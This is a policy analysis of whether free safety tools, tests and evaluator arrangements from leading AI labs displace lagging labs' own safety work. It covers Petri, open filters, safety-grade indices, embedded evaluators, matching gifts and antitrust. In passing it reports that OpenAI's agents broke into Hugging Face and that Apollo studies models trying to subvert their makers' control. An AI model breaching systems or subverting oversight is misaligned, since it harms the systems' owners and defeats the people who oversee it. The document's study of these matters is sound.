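Developers have made more visible use of Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running tests on AI models. Anthropic's Petri runs on it, as The Decoder noted, and Google DeepMind has published some of its tests for dangerous abilities in a form that runs on it too. Anthropic presumably saved some engineering time by not writing that software itself. It probably put at least some of that time into safety work, since it built Petri, a more specialized tool, and gave it away. Inspect comes from a government, though, and a lab may accept software from a public body more readily than from a competitor.

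Filters give a clearer test of substitution, because a lab can use a finished filter instead of building its own. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a free filter that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Nvidia trained a version of it on its own safety data. But Google released its own filter, ShieldGemma, in 2024, and Alibaba and OpenAI followed with Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. Meta's release clearly didn't stop these companies from doing similar work. They are all large companies with commercial reasons to continue, since they need filters for their own products and releasing a free one brings publicity. A small lab that installed Llama Guard and built no filter of its own would not appear in this record of releases.

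OpenAI's filter also leaves more work for the recipient. It classifies messages by rules that the user writes, so a developer has to decide what to forbid before using it. The third version of Petri also leaves more to the recipient than earlier versions did. Anthropic describes an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. Only the developer has these for an unreleased product, so the most realistic tests need a lagging lab's own staff.

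xAI and DeepSeek are the best examples of laggards using free tests. In August 2025 xAI published results for its Grok 4 model on several tests that other organizations had built. One was the MASK honesty test. Another, from Anthropic, measured whether a model flatters users, and a third was a persuasion game from OpenAI. DeepSeek's published safety results for its R1 model include a set of hostile prompts that Anthropic had collected, along with questions that DeepSeek wrote itself.

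The free tests probably added checks that xAI wouldn't otherwise have run, since a lab without a meaningful safety team has little testing to displace. xAI's framework made a release depend on the MASK score, but the Index's reviewers found no procedure tying a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, and they considered the thresholds effectively non-binding. If they were right, the free tests gave xAI numbers to publish without much effect on what it released. DeepSeek used a rival's test and still wrote its own questions, but it's unclear how many it would have written without free tests.

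There is no public account of a lab releasing a riskier model because a rival's tool made the release safer. This is weak evidence against risk compensation, since a lab would have little reason to say it had done so.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Some labs' safety policies take their rivals' behavior into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it requires. Under the framework, OpenAI may adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

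Anthropic also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

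The Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made their promises depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

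These policies are direct evidence that one lab's carelessness can spread to another, as the race models predict. They also mean that helping a laggard can have a benefit that a displacement rate doesn't measure. Suppose a leading lab does 30 units of safety work, and its policy allows it to drop to 20 if a rival releases a model backed by fewer than 15. The laggard does 10. A third lab gives the laggard 10 more, and the laggard cuts its own work by 4, which leaves it with 16. The gift has added 6 units at the laggard, and the leader's policy no longer allows the leader to cut 10 of its own.

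Free safety work can also work against a policy like Anthropic's. If it lets a trailing lab release its next model six months sooner, the leading lab has a smaller lead and is less likely to pause.

The clauses may have other explanations. A company that already wanted looser rules could cite its competitors as a respectable reason, and its lawyers may want room for events they can't foresee. The clauses show what the labs allow themselves to do. Determining how strongly a lab responds to a rival would require a record of the safeguards it lowered and its reasons for lowering them.

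### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic has long argued that a careful lab can start a "race to the top", in which competitors adopt its safety practices to avoid looking worse. Its usual example is the safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities a lab considers dangerous and what the lab will do when a model has them.

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. According to the Index, all five companies had fuller versions by mid-2026.

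OpenAI published its safety framework within three months of Anthropic's, though no law required it to, which fits the idea that it was following Anthropic. But the British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Meta and xAI took 17 months, and published within days of a Paris summit, by which both had promised governments a framework. That deadline explains their timing better than a wish to keep up with Anthropic does.

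Promises to governments don't fully explain developers' records either. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, made the same promise in 2024, but the Index still found no published framework from it in 2026. The Index also found none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. These three Chinese companies face different laws and customers from developers elsewhere, and the Index attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

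New laws may explain the latest improvements. The Index notes that the five companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A framework is one of the easiest safety practices to imitate, because a rival can read the leader's and write something similar in a few weeks. The spread of frameworks is therefore good evidence that labs copy each other's documents, but much weaker evidence that they copy the work behind them.

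### Laggards' safety grades

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its Index, the longest-running comparison of AI developers that lag on safety with those that lead. The institute intends its grades to create "reputational pressure" that offsets the commercial rewards for neglecting safety.

| Developer | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
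| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | Above F |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |

The laggards' grades were rising until the end of 2025. Then Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies had access to the same free tools and papers throughout. Free safety work therefore doesn't seem to generally make laggards complacent, since Meta rose, or generally lead them to improve, since xAI fell. The companies' own choices seem to have mattered more than the free work, although it could still have had a modest effect on either company.

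Grades are a poor substitute for figures on spending. Reviewers judge what a company discloses as well as what it does, so a company can improve its grade by answering questions about work it was already doing. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. The reviewers also decide for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the list of companies has grown from six to nine. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

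The overall grade can also hide low grades in the areas that matter most to a provider who fears a shared catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful systems. The other five companies got an F. In July 2026 no company scored above C-. Years of published research by the leaders have therefore not produced plans that reviewers consider adequate, either at the leaders or at the companies behind them.

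### OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic

The clearest recent test of the race to the top began on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within a lab with much the same access as its employees. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Anthropic began carrying out its side in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees received office space and company hardware, but not access to customer data, legally protected documents or the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

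OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their makers' control, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behavior, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

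The table compares the terms with those of METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) and with METR's terms at Anthropic. Details of the November pilot come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Apollo's other statements about it.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and OpenAI, June 2026 | The model and its written reasoning, over a remote connection, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to review and approve the report |
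| METR and Anthropic, October 2026 | Roughly the internal access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| Apollo and OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people inside the company for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

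OpenAI now lets outsiders see and publish more than it did in June, but this still falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an engagement of only six weeks. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

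OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. By then, OpenAI had therefore kept part of the promise by bringing in credible outsiders, but it had not given them an employee's access.

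Anthropic's own choice of evaluator also falls short of a published standard. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will also fund the evaluation work. A rival that copied this arrangement would not meet the forum's conditions either.

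### What else could explain OpenAI's program

OpenAI worked with outside testers long before Amodei's essay. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and two government institutes had tested its o3 model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and before Anthropic made its commitment, OpenAI let two METR employees and a third researcher work on site for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

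Labs can look as if they are copying one another when they respond to the same incidents and proposals. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both labs expanded outside evaluation after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also began discussing a joint standards body before September. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces those talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind.

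Government pressure also grew. The White House Accord, which both labs signed on September 29, commits each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI's November announcement mentions the Accord but, according to thezvi, not Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week.

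The Accord calls for an independent evaluator, and OpenAI now has four. Only Altman's promise to match Anthropic included an employee's level of access, the part OpenAI hasn't delivered. This suggests that Anthropic's example explains what OpenAI promised, while the incidents and the Accord may be enough to explain what it did. Competitors in the shareholder vote study behaved somewhat similarly, mostly starting voluntary initiatives without reducing the problems already counted against them.

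Anthropic's example may still have had an indirect effect. Because Altman had used the words "employee-like access", journalists and former staff could measure OpenAI's program against them. According to Reuters, both labs at first sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and Anthropic became more open during the talks. METR's published terms at Anthropic allow much more access than OpenAI has given, and OpenAI will find it harder to argue that such terms are impossible while its closest rival is working under them.

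None of this evidence tests the effect of a free tool. When Anthropic made the commitment, it gave OpenAI only an example and a set of terms to copy. Funding for evaluators comes closest to a free tool, since an organization that learns its methods at one lab can use them at the next. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Evaluation groups are still small enough, however, that time spent at one lab may leave less time for another.

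There is mild evidence that outside evaluation has not crowded out the leading labs' own testing so far. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were expanding in-house tests in late 2026, while outside assessment was also growing. But their models were becoming more capable and harder to test, which would increase both kinds of work, and the article gives no budgets or staff numbers.

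The other companies that signed the Accord, including Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, will provide a further test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signers agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. xAI could have copied the leaders for years and didn't, so if it meets that date, the promise to the government will be a more likely reason than the leaders' example.

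## Choosing what to give, on what terms, and how to check the effect

A provider of free safety work can choose what to give and what to ask for in return, though it can't control how a laggard responds. Providers usually publish the work and ask for nothing. They could instead license it to users who agree to disclose how they use it, make the gift depend on the laggard's own safety spending, or match that spending unit for unit.

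### Four ways to give the same amount

The laggard with 100 to spend, which wants a fifth of its resources to go to safety, spends 20 on it without help. An unconditional gift of 20 raises its total safety work only to 24, because the laggard cuts its own work to 4.

Now suppose the provider adds one unit for every unit the laggard spends on safety. If the laggard cuts its own safety spending, it also loses an equal amount of the provider's contribution. A lab that always puts a fifth of its own budget into safety will spend 20, the provider will add 20, and the total will be 40. The provider pays the same 20 in both cases.

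| Terms | Laggard's own safety spending | Total safety | Laggard's spending on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Unconditional gift of 20 | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| Gift of 20 under a license that requires disclosure | 4, or more if disclosure brings outside pressure | 24 or more | 96 or less |
| Gift of 20 if the laggard keeps spending 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| One-for-one match | 20 | 40 | 80 |

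The laggard likes the unconditional gift best because it leaves 96 for the product. It will accept the match if it would otherwise get nothing, but not if it expects the provider to publish the same work next month anyway.

Matching also works only if the laggard wants more safety when safety gets cheaper. A lab that aims for a fixed standard of 20 would spend 10, receive 10 from the match and stop. Total safety would stay at 20, and the match would only save the laggard money. A provider that doesn't know which kind of lab it has could offer a small match first.

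A gift that depends on the laggard's spending is simpler, because the provider knows in advance how much it will spend. The provider could even require the laggard to increase its spending. Under the standard formula for preferences like these, the laggard would spend at most 38 to get the gift, for a total of 58. But the provider won't know that limit, and if it asks for more, the laggard will refuse and the provider will get nothing.

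A fixed spending requirement can also become too low as the laggard's budget grows. Suppose the budget doubles to 200. The laggard would now spend 40 on safety without the gift, but only 24 with it. That still meets a requirement to spend at least 20, so the gift displaces 16 units. Requiring the laggard to spend 20 percent of its budget would keep its own spending at 40.

A disclosure license doesn't change the laggard's budget, so it works only if customers, critics or regulators read the disclosures and act on them. But a provider spends little money on it and can attach it to a tool that anyone can download. The main weakness is that copyright protects a program's code but not the method behind it, so a laggard can write its own version and disclose nothing. Outsiders also can't easily see which tools a lab uses internally.

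Unconditional publication needs no negotiation, and it also helps small labs and academics the provider has never heard of. If the provider has to spend 20 units to produce the work and the displacement rate is 0.8, the laggard gains 4 units of safety, or one for every five spent. If the provider already has the work, publishing it produces the same gain with almost no further spending, and only a serious worry about added risk would justify keeping the work private.

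Matching is suited to forms of help that a provider can withhold, such as staff time, computing power and paid evaluators. For example, a provider could pay for one day of outside evaluation for every day the lagging lab pays for.

### Checking what the laggard spends

Safety spending is hard to verify, partly because it is hard to define. A filter that keeps a chatbot from embarrassing a corporate customer could count as either safety or product work. Suppose the provider caps its match at 20 and the laggard can relabel as much product work as it likes. The laggard then does 4 units of real safety work, relabels 16 units of product work and collects the full 20. Total safety is 24, the same as with an unconditional gift.

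The provider's money has bought at least as much safety as a plain gift would have. But the laggard can now falsely tell a regulator that it has 40 units of safety work, which gives it more reputational cover.

A provider can make cheating harder by matching work that leaves a record outside the safety team, such as invoiced evaluations, rewards paid to people who report faults, or logged computing time for tests. The laggard may then favor whatever the provider counts. For example, if the provider matches only outside testing, the laggard might pay for more tests but assign fewer people to fix the problems those tests find.

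The other obstacle is that nobody can take back published knowledge. A laggard can accept a condition, learn a method and cut its safety staff a year later. The provider's influence then depends on what it has yet to give, such as the next version or help with installation. Tests and filters can preserve that influence because they need regular updates. But once a laggard has read a training method that fits on a few pages, the provider has nothing left to withhold, so it has to set any condition beforehand.

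### The cost of withholding

A gift is conditional only if the provider will withhold it from a laggard that refuses the condition. Some laggards will refuse, perhaps because they don't want a competitor to see their accounts. In the example, total safety is 24 with an unconditional gift, 40 if the laggard accepts the condition, and 20 if it refuses. Setting the condition therefore produces more safety on average than an unconditional gift if the chance of acceptance is above one in five.

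The calculation changes for a laggard that would devote only 5 percent of its resources to safety without help. An unconditional gift of 20 would bring its total to 20, because it would stop spending its own 5. If the provider requires it to keep spending 5, the total is 25 if it accepts and 5 if it refuses. The condition then raises the expected total only if the chance of acceptance is above three in four. Conditions are therefore riskiest with the labs that do the least safety work, which may also be the least willing to accept them.

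These averages don't show who bears the loss. If a provider withholds a method for keeping AI agents within their authorized limits, the laggard's agents stay more dangerous to the people around them, who had no say in the negotiation. Those agents also endanger the provider, so the laggard may guess that the provider will give in. Even a successful negotiation can take months, during which the laggard doesn't have the method.

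It is reasonable for a provider to publish anything that would fix a severe danger and attach conditions to scarcer help. For instance, it could release a monitoring tool to everyone, but offer its engineers' time for installing the tool only to labs that match the contribution.

### A pact to give up one technology for others

A more ambitious provider could ask the laggard to stop pursuing a dangerous technology altogether. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact between two states racing towards a decisive AI breakthrough. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery but also cause an accident that hurts both sides. Neither state knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

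Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard a less advanced one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends and they go back to racing. While the pact lasts, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

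Whether the pact holds depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one of the examples, the winner gains 1 in every period after the breakthrough and the loser loses 4, and the pact holds only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

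If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the pact fails at every gap between leader and laggard, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. When ordinary discoveries have low value, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the pact or drop out without one, but no pact holds when their value is very high.

Sharing technology with the laggard sometimes works where paying it to stay out of the race fails. Stafford and Trager explain that a leader that pays cash pulls further ahead until it no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and will resume racing before it falls too far behind, so the leader has no reason to start paying. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten the leader with a new race.

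The pact can survive without perfect monitoring. If the laggard can do research in secret, it still gains little from cheating when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would do a lot of harm. An accident would also reveal the cheating. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule for delivering them. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to deliver, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating.

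Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though military alliances also help explain this. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons program. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help depend on joining agreements of this kind. This history is some evidence for attaching conditions to help, although countries that join a treaty may have had less interest in weapons to begin with.

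The analysis is a preliminary draft about states, in which the leader shares AI technology in general. A lab that shared only safety tools would probably find the pact harder to sustain, because those tools would do less to keep the laggard close behind.

The draft also suggests, as an idea for later research, that an organization that cares about safety could promise to help whichever competitor is safest. If competitors believed the promise, they might be more careful about safety so that the help wouldn't go to a rival, and the organization might never have to spend anything. The organization would find this promise easier to keep than a threat to withhold help and leave a dangerous fault in place.

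### Safety work that is hard to offset

Even if the terms protect the laggard's safety budget, the laggard can still build something riskier. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell suggests several ways to choose safety work that a lab can't easily offset, though he expects people working on a particular risk to have more precise ideas.

He first suggests favoring work that a lab will take a long time to offset. Suppose a method halves a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious accident. If the laggard needs two years to develop a riskier product that cancels out the improvement, the method removes about 2 percentage points of risk in the meantime. If the laggard has already finished such a model and releases it after three months, the method removes only a quarter of a point. A provider should therefore be most careful with work that would allow the laggard to release a particular model it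 has been holding back.

Trammell also recommends work that mainly protects the system a lab was going to deploy anyway, but he notes that more people may already be working on systems close to release, so additional work on them is more likely to displace somebody's effort. The laggard can't easily offset a free filter for its current chatbot by taking more risk, but it can easily use that filter in place of its own. If a lab has nobody working on how to control much stronger systems, free research on that problem may displace nothing there, but it could encourage the lab to build such systems.

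A provider can choose between these by judging which loss is more likely at the lagging lab. Crowding out is the main concern if the lab has a large testing team and no delayed products, while risk compensation is the main concern if it has hardly any safety staff and a model it is afraid to release.

Trammell also prefers safety work whose effectiveness a lab underestimates. Keeping the work secret would achieve this in principle, but a lab can't use a method it hasn't heard of. One of his commenters proposed the honest approach of correcting people whenever they overestimate how much a piece of work has reduced risk. A provider can do this by publishing its method's failures alongside its successes.

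Trammell also suggests evaluations and a legal cap on capability. Neither makes systems safer directly, and he warns that both could backfire in other ways. A provider that is very worried about added risk might still do more good by paying for evaluations than by giving away another safeguard.

### Reporting borrowed work separately

Free safety work from rivals does less to protect a lagging lab's reputation if outsiders can see which safety work the lab did itself. Suppose the lab announces that its model passed 12 safety tests. A fuller report would show that rivals wrote nine of the tests, a government institute wrote two and the lab wrote one. It would also show that the tests found 40 faults and that the lab fixed 25 before release, so critics could ask about the other 15.

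A provider could require this breakdown in a license or as a condition of staff help, and it could publish the same breakdown for its own models. An outside evaluator could check both.

The drawback is that critics might start to count only original work. Using a good free test is more efficient than writing a second one, but a lab that feared criticism for borrowing might waste engineers' time on duplicates, or make small changes to a borrowed test and rename it. So the number of faults a lab repairs, and the releases it changes or delays because of them, should count for more than who wrote the tests.

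### What antitrust law allows

If a lab attaches conditions to what it gives a rival, the gift becomes an agreement between competitors, and antitrust law can apply. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Publishing a tool independently and without conditions carries the least legal risk because it involves no agreement.

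Antitrust risk also depends on what an agreement covers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety cooperation to sharing information about cyberattacks, which US antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause problems if companies designed it properly. Sharing incident reports, model weaknesses and defensive techniques is similar. Talks about training investment, release dates or the pace of development are riskier, because companies compete on these.

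A match or a spending condition falls in between. It encourages the laggard to do more safety work, but it could also show the provider how a competitor divides its budget. An independent body could hold the accounts and tell the provider only whether the laggard has met the condition.

Any amount of safety work that labs agree on should be a minimum. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* recounts that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology for cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Two labs that agreed to do 20 units of safety work each could look as if they had agreed not to compete by doing more.

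A pact in which the laggard gives up a technology carries the greatest antitrust risk. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts could see even a joint pause for safety as an agreement to restrict output. He points to OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but assisting the project would presumably need the other developer's consent, and that might create an unlawful agreement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection and limits damages, but it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output.

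Subscribers to AI services have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. In September, they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down after Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. But David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic.

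The labs disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The same article describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and theft attempts by Chinese companies. The proposal would help labs share incident reports, but it would not help them form a pact.

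Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a broad antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while also lobbying for regulation. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted clearer guidance.

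The government withdrew its general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. It opened an inquiry into a replacement on February 23, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The FTC asked, among other things, whether guidance is needed on conditional dealing with competitors, a category that could include gifts with conditions. Until new guidance comes, a provider can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. A favorable answer would be reassuring, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

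### Measuring the response

A provider should start measuring before it announces a gift, because a laggard that expects help may cut its own work in advance. The provider should record the laggard's safety staff or engineer-years, the time it spends testing before each release, the number of original tests it writes, the highest level of risk at which it will still release a model, and any products it has delayed for safety reasons. The independent body that checks the terms of a conditional gift can collect all this, but the provider of a published tool has to rely on safety reports, job advertisements and whatever the laggard will tell an outside researcher.

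The provider then needs to compare the laggard with a similar developer that could not use the gift, perhaps because the tool doesn't run on its software. The change at that developer suggests what the laggard would have done without help. Here are some invented results for a gift worth 10 engineer-years.

| Measure | Laggard before | Laggard a year later | Comparison lab before | Comparison lab a year later |
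|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own safety work (engineer-years) | 20 | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| Days of testing before a release | 40 | 30 | 40 | 44 |
| Original tests written in the year | 10 | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Highest accident risk accepted for a release | 1% | 1.5% | 1% | 1% |

The displacement rate follows in four steps:

1. The comparison lab's own safety work grew by 20 percent, from 30 to 36.
2. At the same rate of growth, the laggard would have gone from 20 to 24.
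3. It did 19, so it dropped 5.
4. Dividing 5 by the gift of 10 gives a rate of 0.5.

The laggard now has 29 engineer-years of safety work, including the gift, instead of the 24 it would otherwise have had. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a drop of only 1 in the laggard's own work and a rate of 0.1, because it ignores the growth that would have happened without the gift.

The estimate depends on the quality of the comparison. If the laggard would have grown by anywhere from 10 to 30 percent without the gift, the rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The two labs may also affect each other. If the gift helps the laggard speed up and the comparison lab cuts its own safety work to keep pace, the laggard's cut will look smaller than it is. A provider could get a fairer comparison by randomly choosing some labs to receive its tool a year before others, but the labs that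 waited would be more dangerous during that year. That is hard to justify for a tool that prevents serious harm.

Testing may take fewer days because the free tool is faster, so the provider should check whether the laggard still tests for as many dangers. The higher limit on accepted risk is more worrying, though an unchanged limit wouldn't have ruled out risk compensation.

One year is also too short for a final answer, so the provider should repeat the measurements after two or three years. It should decide in advance which results would make it change its terms, so it isn't tempted to explain away a disappointing figure.

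| Result | Change to consider |
|---|---|
| The displacement rate is well above 0.5 in repeated measurements, and the gift is costly to produce | Replace the unconditional gift with a match or a spending condition |
| The laggard has the tool but rarely runs it | Offer training or installation help instead of more tools |
| The laggard stops writing its own tests and moves the staff to its product | Give more incident reports and fewer finished tests |
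| The laggard accepts more risk or releases a delayed model because of the gift | State the gift's limits more prominently, pay for independent evaluation, and reconsider sharing methods that would make still riskier models releasable |
| The laggard cites the gift in public but publishes no results | Require a breakdown of borrowed and original work in the next license |
| Matched spending rises but repairs and testing don't | Match outside evaluators' invoices instead of the laggard's own accounts |
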